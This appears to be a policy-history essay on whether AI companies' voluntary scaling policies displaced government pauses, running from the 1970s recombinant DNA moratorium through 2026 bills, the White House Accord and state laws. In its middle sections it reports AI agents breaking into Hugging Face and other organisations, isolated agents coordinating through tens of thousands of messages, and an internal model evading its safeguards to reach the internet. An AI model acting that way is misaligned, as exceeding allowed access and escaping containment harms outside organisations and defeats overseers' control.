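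Biologists stopped their work before designing the conditions for continuing it. AI developers kept going while they decided what would make them stop, which is what pause campaigners complain about. The biologists' pause also made formal rules easier to write, because scientists used the time to work out which experiments were dangerous. This supports Christiano's and Karnofsky's hope that voluntary precautions could give regulators something to build on. It gives less support to the idea that promises alone are enough, since the NIH could withhold money from scientists who ignored the guidelines. Governments could not put the same pressure on most AI developers, which raised their money from investors.

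The biologists' restraint may still have displaced a federal law. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, none of which passed. Several would have extended the guidelines to private companies, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against the stricter proposals and could point out that guidelines already existed. New evidence also suggested that the research was less dangerous than they had feared.

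The effect of the guidelines is hard to separate from that of the lobbying and the new evidence. Even if the guidelines were decisive, they displaced a law that would have regulated continuing research rather than a moratorium, because the scientists had already adopted and ended a moratorium themselves.

One government did adopt a pause after the scientists had acted. In July 1976, two weeks after the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council later extended the moratorium while a board of residents studied the evidence, and in February 1977 it allowed the work to continue under the NIH guidelines and extra local rules. Councillors knew about the researchers' precautions and the federal guidelines, but Harvard was planning a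 new laboratory for the work in their city, and residents feared they would bear the consequences of an accident.

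## Later tests: weakened pledges and serious incidents in 2025 and 2026

If company promises had been holding back demand for a pause, demand should have grown when a company withdrew its promise. Anthropic did so on 24 February 2026, when it adopted a scaling policy that no longer committed it to stop. Governments then faced visible danger in July, when AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers. In the autumn, the heads of the leading developers asked to be slowed down.

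### Anthropic withdraws its promise to stop

GovAI explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's scaling policy required the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. Anthropic publishes its own plans in a roadmap and calls the targets "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

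Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Third, discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense when rivals were "blazing ahead".

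Anthropic withdrew the pledge partly because officials were not interested, so their continued lack of interest in the following months is little evidence of what effect the pledge had.

This also weakens the case that defenders of scaling policies made in 2023. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a capability threshold would help it persuade governments to require the same safeguards from every developer. It activated its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, but by its own account the thresholds produced little agreement about the risks. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who had defended the original strategy wrote that the strategy depended heavily on the policies turning into regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen".

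Zvi reported that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no developer's safety promises were worth anything. According to the preemption charge, people who lose faith in company promises should turn to governments. But Zvi wrote, "Certainly this government is not going to help."

### Officials before the July incidents

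The little evidence of how officials reacted that spring suggests they moved slowly. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared the relationship between AI and political institutions to hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that needs a whole day to say hello. This is the impression of one executive who had been asking for regulation.

Earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and others proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A shortage of data centres could eventually slow training, but the proposal would not have stopped anyone from training a more powerful model in existing data centres. People also oppose data centres for reasons other than AI risk. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*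 that American voters decided on roughly 45 local measures about data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones, mainly out of concern about utility bills, noise and strained infrastructure.

On 23 September, 211 days after Anthropic's revision and about ten weeks after the first major incident, Sanders introduced a bill to pause AI development itself. His staff may have started drafting it before July, but the timing still fits a reaction to the incidents better than one to the lost pledge.

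February's change was also small, since Anthropic kept a document called a scaling policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept theirs. Officials who had relied on the industry's promises in general could have carried on doing so, but any who had dropped the idea of a pause because Anthropic had promised to stop would have had a reason to reconsider. If hardly any reconsidered, either few had relied on that promise or few noticed that it had been withdrawn. Either explanation weakens the charge, at least as it applies to officials. It does less to weaken the claim that scaling policies diverted safety advocates, since people who had built careers around company frameworks would not have moved to a campaign for a moratorium within a few months.

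### The incidents and the calls to slow down

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

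In September, an internal OpenAI model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI responded by pausing the training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and said that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Scaling policies were supposed to trigger this kind of pause when a test found a danger, before anything went wrong, but OpenAI paused only after the incident.

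On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warning that swarms of agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He wanted developers to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments to work with industry on the pace of development, and the United States to seek an understanding with China. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

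By 14 September, according to Axios, President Trump had replied that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

These weeks come close to what Leahy and Alfour had wished for in 2023. Company leaders had now said publicly that AI should slow down, though they did not ask for a halt. The president's answer suggests that such statements would not have been enough to persuade an unsympathetic government in 2023 either. Events in Congress provide better evidence for Leahy and Alfour's view.

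### A pause bill reaches Congress

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled their bill eleven days after Amodei's essay. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. In the House version, the pause would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Individuals who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

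A pause had now reached the third step on the scale of traction, an introduced bill. The main AI bills and frameworks of 2023 and 2024 had not included a pause. This one was more demanding than the pause in the March 2023 letter, because it had no fixed end date and the government could prolong it by staffing the department slowly.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and objected to taking the gamble. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements support Leahy and Alfour's belief that insiders who speak plainly make it easier for politicians to ask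 for a halt, although the incidents alone might have persuaded both the employees and the sponsors.

The bill also counts against a strong version of the preemption charge. Several leading developers still had scaling policies in September 2026, yet two members of Congress proposed a pause. Sanders argued that a system smarter than people might act outside their control, which did not require him to show that company promises had failed.

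But two progressive sponsors are far from a majority. Cappelletti wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Both versions went to committee.

### Did the White House Accord preempt a law?

Six days after the bill appeared, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

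None of these layers would stop a training run when a model reached a certain level of capability. A former official of CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, examined the pact's wording in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and he thought any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove a breach of them. The companies promise only that they "will" meet regularly and agree on standards. He found the text less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

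The Accord has several features of a successful preemption. It covered most of the leading American developers at once and required little of them, the combination that reduced officials' support for strict rules in the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues. It also came while calls for tighter guardrails were mounting, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Unlike his speech in Paris, these remarks connect cooperation by companies with the absence of regulation.

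The Accord did not replace a planned law. In Germany in 1995, by contrast, ministers were preparing an ordinance and shelved it in return for industry's promise. Trump had rejected guardrails two weeks before the companies signed. According to the Standard, his administration's Executive Order 14409 also rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did not need to sign the Accord to dissuade the administration from a moratorium, because it already wanted them to press ahead.

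The Accord could still have taken pressure off Congress. If it did, the effect was weak or brief, because by the end of November several of the people it should have reassured were asking for more. It is therefore a plausible case of companies helping a government avoid milder rules, such as compulsory audits. It is not evidence about scaling policies in particular, because it contains neither a capability threshold nor a promise to stop.

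### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2023, the most common reason American officials gave for refusing a pause was that rival countries would carry on. In late September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue could give them a channel to discuss that problem, and China called it an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

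Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described four aims for the talks, none of which was to limit training: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct line for reporting serious incidents.

Afterwards Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentions the agreement. At the APEC summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

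The incident line is the part of this that is most clearly a response to the summer's events. It also fits the White House's pattern of accepting measures for finding out about accidents and refusing any that would prevent companies from training the models that caused them.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in one respect by calling for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Whether such a pact would require a halt depends on who decides when control is at risk, which the principle does not specify.

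### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Their victories and public worry about security and the economy made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who had helped introduce the pause bill in the House, wanted a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top her party's agenda from the first day. Sanders said he would revive the bill when the new Congress met in January.

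On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They included compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, and evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block the training or release of a model that was too dangerous. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. This limit was meant to stop AI systems from improving each other faster than people can follow. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day version of this wait and had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

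Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In October 2023, with a new scaling policy to offer, he had said that a pause made little sense to him. He held the same view in 2026, after Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge and agents had broken into outside systems, so the policy was probably not its source.

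| | Sanders–Casar bill | White House Accord | Amodei's November proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have to stop | Training and release of systems above 10^25 operations, until safety rules exist; superintelligence permanently | Nothing | Use of a new model to build its successor, for 60 to 90 days; anything the government blocks |
| What would trigger the halt | The law taking effect | No trigger | The completion of a new model, or a finding of danger |
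| Who would enforce it | A new federal department, with prison sentences | The companies, their auditors and their boards | The federal government |

Amodei's plan resembles the sequence Hubinger recommended in *RSPs are pauses done right*, in which developers first accept a conditional halt and governments later make it compulsory. Defenders of scaling policies can claim that this sequence began three years late. However, Anthropic had dropped its own conditional halt nine months before asking Congress for a legal one. Its stated reason was coherent, since a legal halt would also bind its rivals. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi is more skeptical of the strategy of leading other companies by example, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

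Others attacked the plan from opposite sides. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but "laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). At the start of December, Congress had passed neither version. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, noted that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

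### Incidents or pledges?

Members of Congress moved further towards a pause in the ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack than they are known to have done in the nearly five months between Anthropic's revision and that attack. This suggests that incidents affected governments more than the state of company promises did. In the German and Cambridge precedents, too, officials acted when they faced a particular problem.

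The comparison is rough because much else changed, including the models, which were far more capable in 2026 than in 2023. Anthropic notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas its models can now use computers and work through long tasks alone. Fear of such systems would probably have grown even without any break-ins. The incidents, the executives' appeals and the employees' statements also came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the bill.

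The change of administration matters most for any conclusion about 2023 and 2024. Biden had required developers to report their safety tests, and his vice-president had asked Congress for legislation, whereas Trump wanted to avoid licensing and international rules. After the Hugging Face attack, and with every major developer asking for a slower pace, a government like Biden's might have gone beyond a voluntary accord. Trump's refusal is therefore weak evidence that no government would have acted. But it shows that a government can refuse a pause even when developers are calling for limits, which makes it harder to treat company reassurance as the main obstacle.

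### When safety frameworks became law

While federal politicians argued, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 turned voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. Europe's AI Act also places duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a code of practice sets out how they can meet them. Anthropic writes that its scaling policy and similar standards helped inform the Californian and New York laws and the European code, all of which call for frontier developers to create and publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI agrees that company frameworks served as a foundation for these measures.

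Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the Californian history supports it. Governor Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, which the largest developers were already doing. This is the best evidence so far for the view, held by Christiano, Karnofsky and others, that voluntary policies would make regulation easier.

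Critics can point out that the voluntary policies of 2023 contained both a written framework and a promise to stop, and that lawmakers made only the framework compulsory. A developer can therefore comply with such a law and never stop training. SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic revised its policy and withdrew its pledge to pause, so the duty to publish a framework evidently did not include a duty to keep a promise to halt in it.

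A law can be weaker than a pause without having displaced one. In California, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that was still much milder than a pause, so the likely alternative to SB 53 was another veto. European negotiators settled the AI Act's main duties in 2023, before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks. The state laws also did not stop Sanders and Casar from proposing something far stricter in Washington.

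The new Congress could provide a better test than any of these. For the first time, legislators will have both a pause bill and a milder plan from a leading developer, based partly on what that developer already does. If the bill's sponsors replace the pause with risk assessments and waiting periods, and say they did so because companies had shown these to be workable, the critics will have the kind of evidence that the record of 2023 and 2024 lacks. If the bill instead fails because of a presidential veto or fear of China, it will have failed for the reasons officials gave before any scaling policy existed.
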